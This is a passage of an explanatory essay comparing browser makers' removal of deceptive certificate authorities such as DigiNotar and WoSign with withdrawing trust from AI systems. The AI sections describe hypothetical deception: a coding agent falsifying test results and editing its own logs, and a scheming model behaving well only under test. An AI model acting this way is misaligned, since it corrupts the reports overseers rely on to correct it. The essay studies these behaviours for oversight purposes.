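# Procedures for Withdrawing Trust from an AI System Found to Be Deceptive

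## How browsers decide whom to trust, and how that compares with trusting an AI

Withdrawing trust from an AI system means deciding that people should stop relying on it for some or all of its work, then restricting it, replacing it or switching it off. The decision is hardest when the system has deceived the people responsible for it, because they can no longer take its account of its work as evidence. AI companies have only a short record of such decisions, but web browser makers have a longer one. Since 2011 they have repeatedly stopped trusting certificate authorities (CAs), the organisations whose signatures browsers rely on to confirm that a website is genuine. Some of those CAs had hidden what they did. Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust*, a blog post on how browser makers govern CAs, reports an average of one major removal every 1.23 years.

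### Opening a bank's website

Suppose a reader types a bank's address into a browser. The browser needs the bank's public key, a long number it uses to check that the server it reaches holds the matching secret key. An attacker on the same network could send their own key instead. To prevent this, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed file that links a public key to a web address. A certificate authority (CA) signed that file after checking that whoever requested it controlled the address.

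The browser now needs a reason to believe the CA. It carries a root store, a list of CA keys that it trusts by default, but the key that signed the bank's certificate is normally not on the list. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, forbids CAs to sign website certificates directly with a root key. The root key signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's key signs the bank's. So the browser works its way up a chain:

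1. The bank's certificate carries the address that the reader typed, and today falls within its dates.
2. The signature on the bank's certificate matches the intermediate's key.
3. The signature on the intermediate's certificate matches a root key.
4. That root key is in the root store.

If any of these checks fails, the reader sees a warning instead of the bank's site. If they all succeed, the reader knows that a CA was satisfied that the holder of this key controlled this address. That is useful, but the bank may still be insolvent, and a fraudster who registers a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it.

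The weakness of the arrangement is in step 4. The browser accepts any root in the store, even if the bank has never dealt with that CA. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) points out that a malicious CA could therefore impersonate any website. A CA can also create this risk by mistake. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* reports that in 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust mistakenly issued intermediate certificates to two customers who should have received ordinary ones. Each could sign for any address on the internet, and sixteen months later someone used one to forge a certificate for google.com. The safety of the bank's customers therefore depends on every CA in the store, and the bank has no say over which CAs are included.

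### The four root programs

That choice belongs to the root programs, the teams and rules that decide which CAs are in a root store. The four large ones are at Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft. Their lists differ substantially. In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues counted 432 root certificates in Microsoft's store, 159 in Apple's and 158 in Mozilla's, with only 123 common to all three. These differences affected very few of the certificates that websites hold, which sit at the end of a chain. Of roughly 585,000 such certificates that were trusted, just 27 were trusted by only one of the three companies. A small number of CAs issue most certificates, and every program accepts those CAs. For a CA with ordinary commercial customers, losing even one large program is close to losing the business, since few websites will accept a warning being shown to everyone who uses a particular browser.

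The programs also differ in how widely and how quickly their decisions take effect. Ubuntu and Android base their root stores on Mozilla's, so a decision made for Firefox can affect much more than that browser. Google can change Chrome's list without users doing anything. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it usually does so about once a quarter, with extra updates when safety requires them. Apple (2026) ties new inclusions to two operating system releases a year.

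### What the programs can see

All four programs draw on the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together in the CA/Browser Forum. Signing a certificate that breaks these rules is called misissuance, even if it harms no one.

The oldest check on compliance is the audit. Every CA must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and Mozilla and Google allow no gaps between the periods covered. The rules of the CCADB, a database that several root programs share, require a public report that lists each certificate and site in scope and every incident from the period (CCADB, 2026). The auditor should also say whether the CA described each incident fairly. Root programs do not usually remove a CA because an auditor found fault. That seems right, since removal for every adverse finding would give CAs a strong motive to hide problems from their auditors. Standard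 audit statements leave out a good deal, and for audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require CAs to obtain a second, more detailed report on what the auditor tested and the results.

Between audits, CAs must report their own failures. Mozilla treats any failure to follow its policy as an incident, even a procedural slip, and CAs must answer questions about incidents in public until the matter is resolved. The shared guidelines that took effect in March 2025 allow 72 hours for a first disclosure and 14 days for a full report with a root cause, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Incident Response Done Right*. Google's policy calls for reports that are "detailed, candid, timely, and transparent". A CA that conceals a fault therefore commits a second violation, which the root program can often prove more easily than the first.

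Certificate Transparency (CT) depends much less on the CA's cooperation than audits and incident reports do. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to a public log, a database from which entries can't be removed without detection. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which records when it received the draft, and the CA normally puts the SCT into the finished certificate. Browsers reject a certificate without two or three SCTs from at least two log operators. Anyone can run a monitor that reads the logs and alerts the bank when a certificate it never requested appears for its address. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires SCTs for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Desktop Firefox added the requirement much later, in version 135.

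An SCT also includes a date, which a CA cannot alter because the log signs it, whereas a CA can write any date into its own certificate. SCTs later helped to expose backdating by WoSign, a Chinese CA.

CT exposes bad certificates but does not prevent them. A dishonest log can issue an SCT and then never publish the certificate, or show different contents to different people. Using an automated prover, Treitz (2026) found in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that plain CT identifies the guilty party only if the log is honest. Browsers do not look up each certificate in the logs themselves, partly because doing so would reveal to the log which sites a person visits. As a partial remedy, Chrome lets users opt in to sending a sample of SCTs to Google, which checks that the logs published the corresponding certificates. In the formal model, that check removes the need to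 assume an honest log.

### What the programs can do

When a CA breaks the rules, a root program has a range of measures, which differ mainly in how many innocent websites they hit.

| Measure | What browsers stop accepting | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one certificate | That certificate | Everything else the CA signed |
| Block an intermediate | Every certificate under it | The CA's other intermediates |
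| Withdraw one purpose | For example, the root's email certificates | Its website certificates |
| Set a cutoff date | Certificates issued after the date | Older certificates, until they expire |
| Remove the root | Everything that depends on it | Only what another trusted CA has also signed |

Revocation, the mildest of these, has long been the least reliable. When a CA revokes a certificate, the revocation still has to reach every browser. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counted about four million revoked certificates, of which Chrome's hand-picked list covered 35,000, or about 1%. For years, many browsers went on accepting certificates that CAs had revoked. Similarly, when a company announces that it has withdrawn something, the withdrawal may not have taken effect everywhere. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates and refreshes it every 12 hours. Intermediates are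 few enough for browser makers to handle centrally, and *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) describes block lists that all four ship with their software.

To distrust a CA in stages, a root program mainly uses a cutoff date. It rejects certificates the CA issues after that date and removes the CA later. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) uses the date in the SCT, so the CA cannot evade the cutoff by backdating certificates. Certificates from before the cutoff stay valid until they expire, and Google deletes the root once none are left. This gives websites time to move, but it also means Chrome goes on trusting certificates from a CA that Google has already judged unfit. Microsoft has a similar date setting for Windows. It can also "disallow" a root, which is harsher than removal because users cannot then restore trust by installing the root by hand.

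### Who pays and who decides

A certificate authority (CA) chooses and pays its own auditor. Unmitigated Risk compares this to the arrangements at Enron and Wirecard before they collapsed, where auditors missed enormous frauds. Root programs have some protection because they can reject an audit and order another at the CA's expense, or insist on a different auditor. But they don't normally choose the auditor, and much of what the auditor sees comes from the CA.

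The root program alone makes the final decision. Mozilla may remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason", either immediately or on a planned date. Google's *Apply for inclusion* claims the same discretion and requires a root to bring Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it. Neither company has to prove that anyone was harmed. A CA can appeal Mozilla's decision to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, which is also part of Mozilla and whose ruling is final. Under Microsoft's *Program Requirements*, which the company planned to revise in April 2026, a CA that received a request to revoke a certificate had 24 hours to comply or ask for an exception, and Microsoft decided whether to grant it.

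Four companies have a lot of power over certificate authorities (CAs). Supporters can argue that each browser maker is deciding what its own product will accept on its users' behalf, and that no CA has a right to be included. But a CA can lose most of its business without an outside hearing. Publicity provides some of the accountability that a court otherwise would, since incident reports are open and Mozilla commits to announcing removals for misconduct.

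### What counts as deception in an AI model

Investigators can ask what a certificate authority's managers knew and when, but deception by an AI model needs a definition that does not depend on knowing the model's thoughts or require it to be conscious. A workable definition has three conditions. First, the model gives the people responsible for it a false picture through what it writes, does or leaves out. Second, it had the information to give them a true one. Third, it would have acted differently if misleading them had made no difference to the outcome.

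Take a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software with little supervision, and suppose it reports that all tests passed when several would have failed. There are at least four ways this could have come about:

- It ran the wrong set of tests and reported the result faithfully. That is an error.
- It ran no tests and produced the sort of sentence that usually ends such a task. That is a hallucination, a fluent invention.
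- The company deploying it had told it to report success regardless. It followed a bad instruction, and the company is the first party whose trustworthiness is in doubt.
- It ran the tests, saw the failures and altered the record so that nobody would notice. That is deception.

The second case differs only slightly from the fourth. An agent that ran no tests has a record of its own actions, so it had the information to report truthfully, but there is no sign that its false report served to mislead. The distinction matters because developers can correct errors and hallucinations by testing and retraining, whereas a deceptive model corrupts the reports that testing and retraining rely on.

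Root programs can usually avoid the question of intent, because a certificate either meets the Baseline Requirements or does not. Few outputs of an AI model have a standard that exact. A customer who wants to withdraw trust for deception, not just poor work, has to argue about why the model did what it did.

A model is scheming when it pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides this from its overseers. This is more serious than one concealed test failure, which may be a shortcut in a single task. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, in order to keep freedoms it would otherwise lose, is scheming, and its good test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

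An AI overseer is an AI model that monitors, grades or approves the work of other AI models. It is the closest thing in AI to a CA, because people rely on its approval when they decide to trust other systems. Trust in an ordinary model mostly affects how people treat that model's own work. If an overseer turns out to have been deceptive, everything it approved needs to be rechecked, including the work of models that did nothing wrong.

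### Who could act as the root program for AI

Nobody in AI has all three advantages of a browser's root program: it is separate from the certificate authorities it judges, much of the evidence it sees is public, and it enforces its decision in every up-to-date copy of its browser.

The AI developer comes closest to a browser vendor in knowledge and control. It holds the training records, can examine the model's internal workings, and can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But it is judging its own product and loses revenue if it withdraws it, as if a certificate authority ran the root program that decided whether to trust it. A business customer has no such conflict and can stop using a model without anyone's permission. However, it sees only its own transcripts, and its decision protects only itself, like a person deleting a root certificate from their own computer.

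A cloud host rents out computing power and often resells access to models. It most resembles a browser maker because it sits between a developer and many customers, and it can withdraw a model from all of its customers at once. But it earns money from each use, may have promised not to read what customers send, and cannot stop them from finding the same model elsewhere. A regulator is independent and can compel disclosure, but it cannot shut off a model itself, and its authority is limited to its own jurisdiction. It typically has to give reasons and face review in court, which makes it slower than a root program but fairer to the accused.

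Two further differences affect all four. A CA's key is useless for public websites once browsers refuse it, but a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) can be downloaded will run on any sufficiently powerful machine, even after trust in it is withdrawn. A model also changes identity more easily than a company does. Mozilla and Google warn CAs not to assume that trust passes to a new owner. The same doubt arises each time an AI is updated, because the retrained version may or may not have kept the fault.

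### Four questions for every case

The removals since 2011 differ in almost every detail, but the same four questions apply to each of them and to the AI cases:

- Evidence: how much did the decision-maker need, and did it come from the accused party or from a source that party could not alter?
- Staging: did trust end all at once or in steps, and what remained exposed in the meantime?
- Dependence: who relied on the removed party, and how long did they need to find a replacement?
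- Appeal: who could contest the decision, before whom, and on what terms could the removed party return?

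## How DigiNotar lost all trust after hiding a break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority set up by notaries in 1998. It sold website certificates under its own name and also issued certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to forge certificates, and DigiNotar kept quiet about it for six weeks. Once the news came out, every major browser stopped trusting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt about three weeks later.

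The fullest account comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. Fox-IT wrote two reports under the name "Operation Black Tulip", an interim one in less than a week and a final one a year later.

### The break-in and the silence

On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software. The servers that signed certificates were in a separate part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reports that the intruder worked through the office network for two weeks and reached the signing servers on 1 July. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), explains that one weak administrator password gave access to all the signing servers because they belonged to the same Windows domain.

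The intruder first tried to forge certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July, making 283 that day. The intruder made another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July. Fox-IT counted 531 forgeries in all, including 38 for Google addresses, 22 for Skype, 25 for the CIA's website and 14 for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

DigiNotar had a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, it revealed 128 certificates that nobody had ordered, and they revoked them at once. The next day they found 129 more, which they revoked on 21 July, and a script containing a message from the intruder. They brought in an outside security firm on 25 July and revoked another 75 certificates on 27 July. On 28 July they saw that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the forged certificates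 was still valid. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the break-in.

DigiNotar told none of the browser makers, although 17 of the forged certificates were for the site where Firefox users download add-ons. It did not tell the Dutch government either. DigiNotar's contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the state's certificate system, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a report by the government's audit service (Dirkx, 2012). The company reported the crime to the police on 5 September, when the affair was already national news.

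### The forged Google certificate

DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in the three rounds but missed one that the intruder had made for Google on 10 July. From 4 August, someone used it to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran on a huge scale. Fox-IT thought the attacker had probably fed false answers to the servers that translate web addresses into network locations, so people who typed Google's address reached a fake site. Most browsers gave no warning because the certificate led back to a root they trusted.

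Many browsers also checked DigiNotar's status server to see whether the certificate was still valid. The server had no record of the serial number, and under the standard of the time it normally returned "good" for unknown numbers. It sent that response 654,313 times to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims is less certain because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't make this check. The attacker could probably read victims' email, and could also steal login cookies that would give access to their mailboxes later.

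Chrome rejected the certificate because it had an extra safeguard for Google's own sites. In the last days of August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. Germany's government cybersecurity team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar's staff could not find the certificate in their own system, so they had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that one. The revocation took effect at 19:09 that evening.

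Browser makers acted within days. Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root, Chrome blocked a list of known forgeries on 31 August, and US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011) records that Microsoft removed DigiNotar's roots from its trust list. Even with the root removed, Firefox could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another CA had cross-signed it, so on 6 September Mozilla (2011) marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted. DigiNotar's customers got no transition period. In several later removals, browser makers gave websites time to switch to another CA, though they used an emergency block again in 2026, against the CA eMudhra.

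### Why no safe subset could be kept

It would have been much less disruptive to block the forgeries and leave DigiNotar's genuine certificates alone. Fox-IT's investigation showed why this was impossible.

DigiNotar kept the logs of its signing software on the signing servers. The intruder had full control of those servers and had deleted records on them. Investigators could therefore treat a suspicious log entry as some evidence of a forgery, but they couldn't clear a server because its logs had no such entries. The logs showed 531 forgeries, but investigators could recover only 333 of the certificates, including the one from the Google forum. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate, some of them on servers whose logs showed no forgeries. Software errors may explain some of these. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify the total number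 of forged certificates.

Fox-IT thought the signing software could probably also produce a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate, differing only in its key. From 1 September, DigiNotar's status server returned "revoked" for any serial number missing from the company's records, which blocked forgeries with unknown numbers but not those that copied a genuine certificate's number. A cutoff date could also miss forgeries. Firefox's first block was stricter for certificates dated after 1 July 2011, but Mozilla's Daniel Veditz conceded to a reader that an intruder with the right kind of access could forge the dates. Certificate Transparency logs, which now provide an independent date, did not yet exist.

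Fox-IT made one exception to the list of certificates that had to be withdrawn, for an authority that served electronic payments in shops. The intruder had broken into that authority's server too, but to use a signing key, someone had to put a smartcard into a locked hardware device. DigiNotar had left many of its keys permanently active and had no record of when staff inserted or removed the cards. But it reported that this authority's card had stayed in a vault throughout, in which case the intruder could not have signed anything there. The intruder could not have moved the card over the network, though Fox-IT still had to take DigiNotar's word that it had stayed in the vault.

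An AI developer would face the same problem with a coding agent that had been able to edit its own logs. If the agent falsified some entries, the developer can't use the others to tell which of its past work is sound, and has to treat everything from that period as suspect. The developer can still review the agent's code directly, though slowly. Browser makers had no such option, because a browser could not tell a fraudulent DigiNotar certificate from a legitimate one.

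### The Dutch state's own certificates

The Dutch government had its own certificate system, PKIoverheid. Several CAs, including DigiNotar, issued certificates under its state-owned root. In a call on 30 August, DigiNotar told GOVCERT that the intruder had compromised only its own-brand certificates. GOVCERT advised Mozilla that DigiNotar issued the government certificates separately and that they were safe, and Mozilla agreed to exempt them from its block.

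The exemption lasted a few days. Fox-IT had found no forged government certificates, but on the afternoon of Friday 2 September it told DigiNotar and GOVCERT that it could not rule them out. The intruder had held administrator rights on the server that issued government certificates, and two serial numbers on that server matched nothing in the records. The government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. The exemption had relied on DigiNotar's statement of 30 August, which may have been an honest mistake, but by then DigiNotar's word was poor evidence.

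Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the justice inspectorate's review of the government's response, describes the next hours. Senior officials met at 17:00, and ministers at 21:00. They decided to withdraw trust from DigiNotar and take over its operations. DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco Data Security International, agreed to this by phone that night. At about one in the morning, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, said on television that he could not guarantee that government websites were reliable. By ten that morning, the state was running the company's certificate operations.

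The government took charge of DigiNotar after renouncing it because someone had to keep revoking certificates and maintaining the records while customers moved elsewhere. Officials also feared that browser makers would otherwise distrust the state's root, and with it the government certificates from every other CA. Dirkx calls the takeover a leap in the dark, because its legal basis was unsettled and the government did not know what other services DigiNotar sold.

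The government also had no list of which public bodies held DigiNotar certificates or what they used them for. The tax office, the land registry, municipalities and DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services, could all have been affected. Lawyers had to file court documents on paper. Officials worried most about automated traffic between computer systems, including payments, because a program may stop when a certificate is rejected.

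Microsoft was planning a Windows update that would block every DigiNotar certificate. If Dutch officials called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the officials would lose the public's trust, but if they called them unsafe, they might cause the disruption themselves. They asked Microsoft to wait, and it delayed the update for the Netherlands by a week. The delay gave organisations time to replace their certificates but left Dutch Windows users without the update's protection during that week.

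The government left each organisation to arrange its own replacements. Officials thought a central scheme would become a vast bureaucracy, and they did not want to decide who should go first. Logius watched for bottlenecks at the other CAs. The main dates were:

| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | The government publicly renounced DigiNotar |
| 14 September | The telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration to issue certificates for legally binding signatures |
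| 20 September | A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt |
| 28 September | DigiNotar's government and legal-signature certificates were all revoked |
| 1 November | Most of its other public certificates were revoked |

Replacing the government certificates took almost four weeks, and clearing out most of the rest took two months. Even then, certificates for one tax system stayed in use because the tax administration had added security measures and accepted the remaining risk. Dirkx found that services had escaped major damage partly through luck, because the bad news arrived on a Friday and officials had a weekend to prepare.

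OPTA's decision conflicted with the interior ministry's plan for an orderly move, and affected parties, including some public bodies, took the regulator to court. The Rotterdam district court ruled on one challenge in May 2013, twenty months after the decision and long after the bankruptcy (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013).

The browser makers' decisions got no such review. In a comment on Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), one reader complained that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner", at the expense of innocent customers. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox and that leaving it there would endanger far more people than removing it. This is a stronger argument for acting at once than against a later review, although by then there would have been little of DigiNotar left to save.

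### Was it the break-in or the silence?

In its post, Mozilla gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely: the company had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many forged certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. It contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, a much larger CA. In March 2011 an attacker had broken into several of Comodo's resellers and obtained certificates for sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. The same person may well have carried out both attacks, since Prins reports that a phrase the intruder left at DigiNotar had also turned up at Comodo. Comodo reported the forgeries immediately, browser makers blocked them individually, and Comodo stayed in the root stores.

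Comparing DigiNotar with Comodo does not isolate the effect of honesty, because the two break-ins also differed in depth. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, pointed out that the attack on DigiNotar reached all of its core certificate servers, while the one on Comodo was more contained. Comodo could therefore identify its forged certificates, but DigiNotar could not have given Mozilla a reliable list even if it had reported the break-in on the first day.

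If DigiNotar had reported the break-in on 19 July, it would probably still have lost its existing certificates. The intruder already controlled the servers, and the internet standard that Fox-IT cites requires a compromised certificate authority's certificates to be revoked. But browser makers would have had sixteen days to act before the start of the mass interception in Iran, which exposed hundreds of thousands of people. DigiNotar might also have had a chance to return with new keys, although its poor security may have made that chance slim. Its silence probably ended that chance. Mozilla stressed that the removal was "not a temporary suspension" and said the failure to notify left it deeply concerned about future breaches.

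Comodo's record also had faults. SSLMate lists a case from 2008 in which a Comodo reseller issued a certificate for a Mozilla address without checking who controlled it. Comodo had left that check to its resellers, which was also the underlying fault in 2011. Several readers of Mozilla's post asked why Comodo was still trusted. Its size may have helped, though Mozilla did not say so. Another reader replied that removing a CA that had reported its own mistake would teach the others never to report theirs.

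## How WoSign and StartCom were removed for deception

WoSign, a Chinese CA, concealed its own conduct, whereas DigiNotar had concealed an attack by someone else. In 2016 WoSign backdated certificates so that browsers would accept a type they had banned. It had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, without telling Mozilla. WoSign's managers denied both until the evidence was overwhelming. On 24 October 2016 Mozilla announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from either company. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) gives "the levels of deception" as the reason.

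The case began on 17 August 2016, when GitHub's security team told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for a GitHub address without permission, according to *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (Whalley, 2016). WoSign's software had let a customer prove control of one address and then add any others to the order. A week later Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation, opened a public discussion. *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016) listed three incidents, one of which involved a certificate that a researcher had obtained that summer, although its start date was 20 December 2015.

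### Why a CA would falsify a date

To sign a certificate, a CA runs it through a hash function, a formula that condenses a file into a short string, and then signs the string. If an attacker can construct two certificates with the same string, a signature on one is also valid for the other. SHA-1, a hash function that CAs had used for years, had become too weak to prevent this. The Baseline Requirements therefore banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016.

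Browsers still had to accept older SHA-1 certificates, and they told old from new by the start date, which the CA writes itself. A CA could sign a SHA-1 certificate in March 2016 and date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. The false date might also hide the violation from the CA's next audit.

Some customers badly wanted such certificates because their old equipment could not handle the replacement, SHA-256. In February 2016 a payment processor, WorldPay, asked for eight of them to keep its card terminals working. After a public discussion, the browser makers reluctantly let WorldPay's CA, Symantec, issue them. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was at the industry meeting that discussed the request. *WoSign and StartCom*, Mozilla's evidence document of 26 September, pointed out that by the time of that meeting every CA should have known it needed permission.

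### What the timestamps proved

The strongest evidence came from SCTs, the timestamps that the logs issue. A CA obtains an SCT before it signs the finished certificate, so it must have signed any certificate containing an SCT from 18 January on or after that date.

Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list of suspected violations, identifies three SHA-1 certificates that fail this test. All three had a start date of 20 December 2015, China time, but their SCTs were dated 4, 5 and 18 January 2016. WoSign had signed them after the ban, and anyone who trusted the log could confirm this without relying on WoSign's records.

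Three more certificates had the same start date and SCTs from 31 December. These were also backdated, by at least ten days, but the SCTs do not show that WoSign broke the ban. An SCT gives only the earliest time WoSign could have signed a certificate, so it may have signed these on 31 December, the last permitted day, or later.

A delay between writing the date and contacting the log could not plausibly explain gaps this long. Mozilla examined all 898 WoSign certificates of the same kind that contained SCTs. The usual gap was under three hours, and apart from these six, the longest was 51 hours.

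### What the calendar suggested

Most of WoSign's SHA-1 certificates had no SCT, so Mozilla had to rely on patterns in those certificates. Investigators found 939 SHA-1 certificates that shared an unusual fixed expiry time, midnight in China at the end of 29 December 2016. Of these, 62 had a start date of Sunday 20 December 2015, which was not a working day in China. The other 877 had start dates between Monday and Friday, except for 13 on a Saturday and four on a Sunday that was an official working day. This pattern suggested that WoSign's staff approved these certificates by hand.

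The times of day also suggested backdating. The other certificates' start times clustered in Chinese office hours, with a dip at lunch, while those of the 62 were spread across all 24 hours. This is consistent with a program replacing the date but not the time. Some of the 62 also had a matching SHA-256 certificate for the same website, dated 2016. In one case, the log's timestamps for the two certificates were 17 seconds apart.

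The evidence of backdating is much stronger for the group of certificates than for any single one, and it does not prove that WoSign backdated any particular certificate. Staff could have worked one exceptional Sunday, although it is hard to see why they would have approved orders around the clock.

A researcher at the security company Computest obtained two of the 62 certificates in an experiment, by changing one value in a request to StartCom's automatic service. Both were SHA-1 certificates signed by WoSign. According to WoSign's records, it issued them on 23 and 28 June 2016, but both had the December start date. WoSign's systems could therefore still produce that false date six months later.

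### What WoSign admitted, and when

In its final incident report of 16 September, WoSign (2016) said it had spent almost a week individually checking 64 suspect certificates, slightly more than Mozilla had listed. It admitted to misissuing eight and blamed two software bugs. It cited an email of 30 December 2015 in which Wang ordered an end to SHA-1 with "NO EXCEPTION!"

| Certificates among Mozilla's 62 | Evidence of backdating | WoSign's answer in September |
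|---|---|---|
| 3 | SCTs from after the ban | Misissued because of a bug |
| 3 | SCTs from 31 December | Misissued because of the same bug |
| 2 | A researcher obtained them in June 2016 | Misissued because of leftover code |
| 54 | Patterns in dates and times | Properly issued in 2015 |

WoSign said the twins existed because customers had bought a SHA-1 certificate before the ban and come back months later for a newer one. That is plausible for some of them, but it does not explain why so many were dated Sunday, 20 December. WoSign also said that its daily totals did not rise unusually on that date. But Mozilla's argument concerned only the small group of certificates that staff seemed to approve by hand, and a rise in that group could be hard to see in the totals, since WoSign issued 101,485 certificates in 2015, or about 280 a day.

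WoSign admitted to eight certificates, exactly the ones that outsiders could already prove. Similarly, if an AI model admitted to each false report only after overseers had shown it the log, they would learn almost nothing from its admissions about what they had not yet found.

The next piece of evidence involved Tyro, an Australian payments company. Tyro had a SHA-1 certificate due to expire on 7 June 2016, and in May its usual CA supplied a SHA-256 replacement. On 8 June a log recorded a new SHA-1 certificate for the same addresses. StartCom had issued it with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The certificate mixed features of StartCom's old and new systems in a way that Mozilla had seen in only one other certificate, also for Tyro.

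Mozilla thought it more likely that Tyro had found in May that it still needed SHA-1, and that StartCom had backdated a pair of certificates for it. Otherwise, Tyro would have gone to an unfamiliar CA six months early, just before Christmas, when payment companies avoid changing their systems, and then left the certificates unused until its old one expired.

PKI Consortium (2016), an industry body, reports that in October WoSign admitted backdating 64 certificates, after Mozilla had found forensic evidence. That total matches Mozilla's 62 plus the two for Tyro. According to SecurityWeek, Wang had approved backdated certificates, and WoSign relieved him of his duties as chief executive. This was deception and not just poor software, since WoSign knew the true dates and the false ones were useful only because browsers would otherwise have rejected the certificates.

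Mozilla proposed its sanction on 26 September, before this admission. It had cryptographic proof that WoSign had signed three certificates after the ban, the results of an outsider's experiment, and a strong inference about the rest. That seems enough, because a root program has to decide whether it can rely on the CA in future, and doesn't need the certainty about each certificate that a court might.

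### The secret purchase of StartCom

WoSign was free to buy another CA, but Mozilla's policy required it to report the change of ownership. In *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, Markham (2016) traced the sale through company registers in three jurisdictions. WoSign owned a Hong Kong company, which owned a British company. Around 1 November 2015, the British company bought all of StartCom's shares from its 15 shareholders, and Wang became StartCom's sole director.

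A few months later, on 23 February 2016, Wang denied to Mozilla that StartCom's legal ownership had changed. On 2 September he wrote that WoSign and StartCom were independent companies. A week later Markham published the records, and Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. When a former employee tried to draw attention to the sale, StartCom responded with legal threats, although the records were public. The two companies also voted separately on seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, which allows one vote per corporate group. Their votes did not decide any of the ballots.

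Mozilla also found signs that the companies shared their systems. StartCom closed its website for an upgrade on 18 December 2015 and reopened it four days later. From then on, the serial numbers on its certificates, written in hexadecimal, always began with a digit from 1 to 6, as WoSign's did. WoSign sent Mozilla the code that it said produced these numbers, but the pattern did not appear when investigators ran it. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

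Mozilla concluded that WoSign and StartCom shared so much ownership, infrastructure and control that any action against one should apply to both. The Tyro certificates strengthened the case by showing that WoSign's practice had spread to StartCom. WoSign's largest shareholder, Qihoo 360, then promised to separate the two and asked browser makers to judge them individually, but Mozilla did not accept that as a reason to spare StartCom. If it had, a CA could have put its riskiest work in a subsidiary and separated from it when the subsidiary was caught.

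### The plan of October 2016

On 13 October Kathleen Wilson, who had the final say on Mozilla's root store, published a draft decision. Wilson (2016), in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, wrote that WoSign had knowingly bent the rules and had continued the deception after Mozilla asked about it directly. Her plan, which Mozilla adopted with small changes eleven days later, had these main parts:

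- Firefox would reject certificates from either company with a start date after 21 October 2016.
- If anyone discovered more backdating to get around this cutoff, Mozilla would remove all the companies' roots immediately and permanently.
- Mozilla would block the known backdated certificates individually.
- Mozilla would remove the old roots later, once customers had had time to move.

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong branch of Ernst & Young.

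WoSign could apply to return from 1 June 2017, but only with new roots. Wilson set five conditions:

1. WoSign had to list the changes it would make to prevent further violations.
2. It had to make those changes and write them into its published rules, including a ban on backdating by more than a day.
3. An outside auditor had to confirm publicly that it had made them.
4. It had to pass a full audit against the Baseline Requirements, including a security audit of its issuing systems.
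5. Every certificate had to contain SCTs from at least one Google log and one log run by neither Google nor WoSign.

Wilson's final version, in *WoSign*, a ticket in Mozilla's public tracker, made the security audit a separate, sixth condition. It also softened the last condition, because the companies had said it was hard to find another log that could handle their volume. They could temporarily use their own log if they showed that they were still looking for another.

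The process was more open than DigiNotar's removal, and slower. It took two months from Markham's first post to the final decision, partly because Mozilla knew of no attack in progress. WoSign could answer each allegation, and Mozilla cleared it of one. WoSign had issued someone else a certificate for Alibaba's domain alicdn.com, but Mozilla accepted that an attacker had briefly controlled the site and that WoSign was not to blame. WoSign also suggested that Mozilla restrict it to the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. Nobody outside Mozilla reviewed the final decision, and Wilson, who made it, had also signed the investigators' report.

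### A cutoff based on the suspect's own dates

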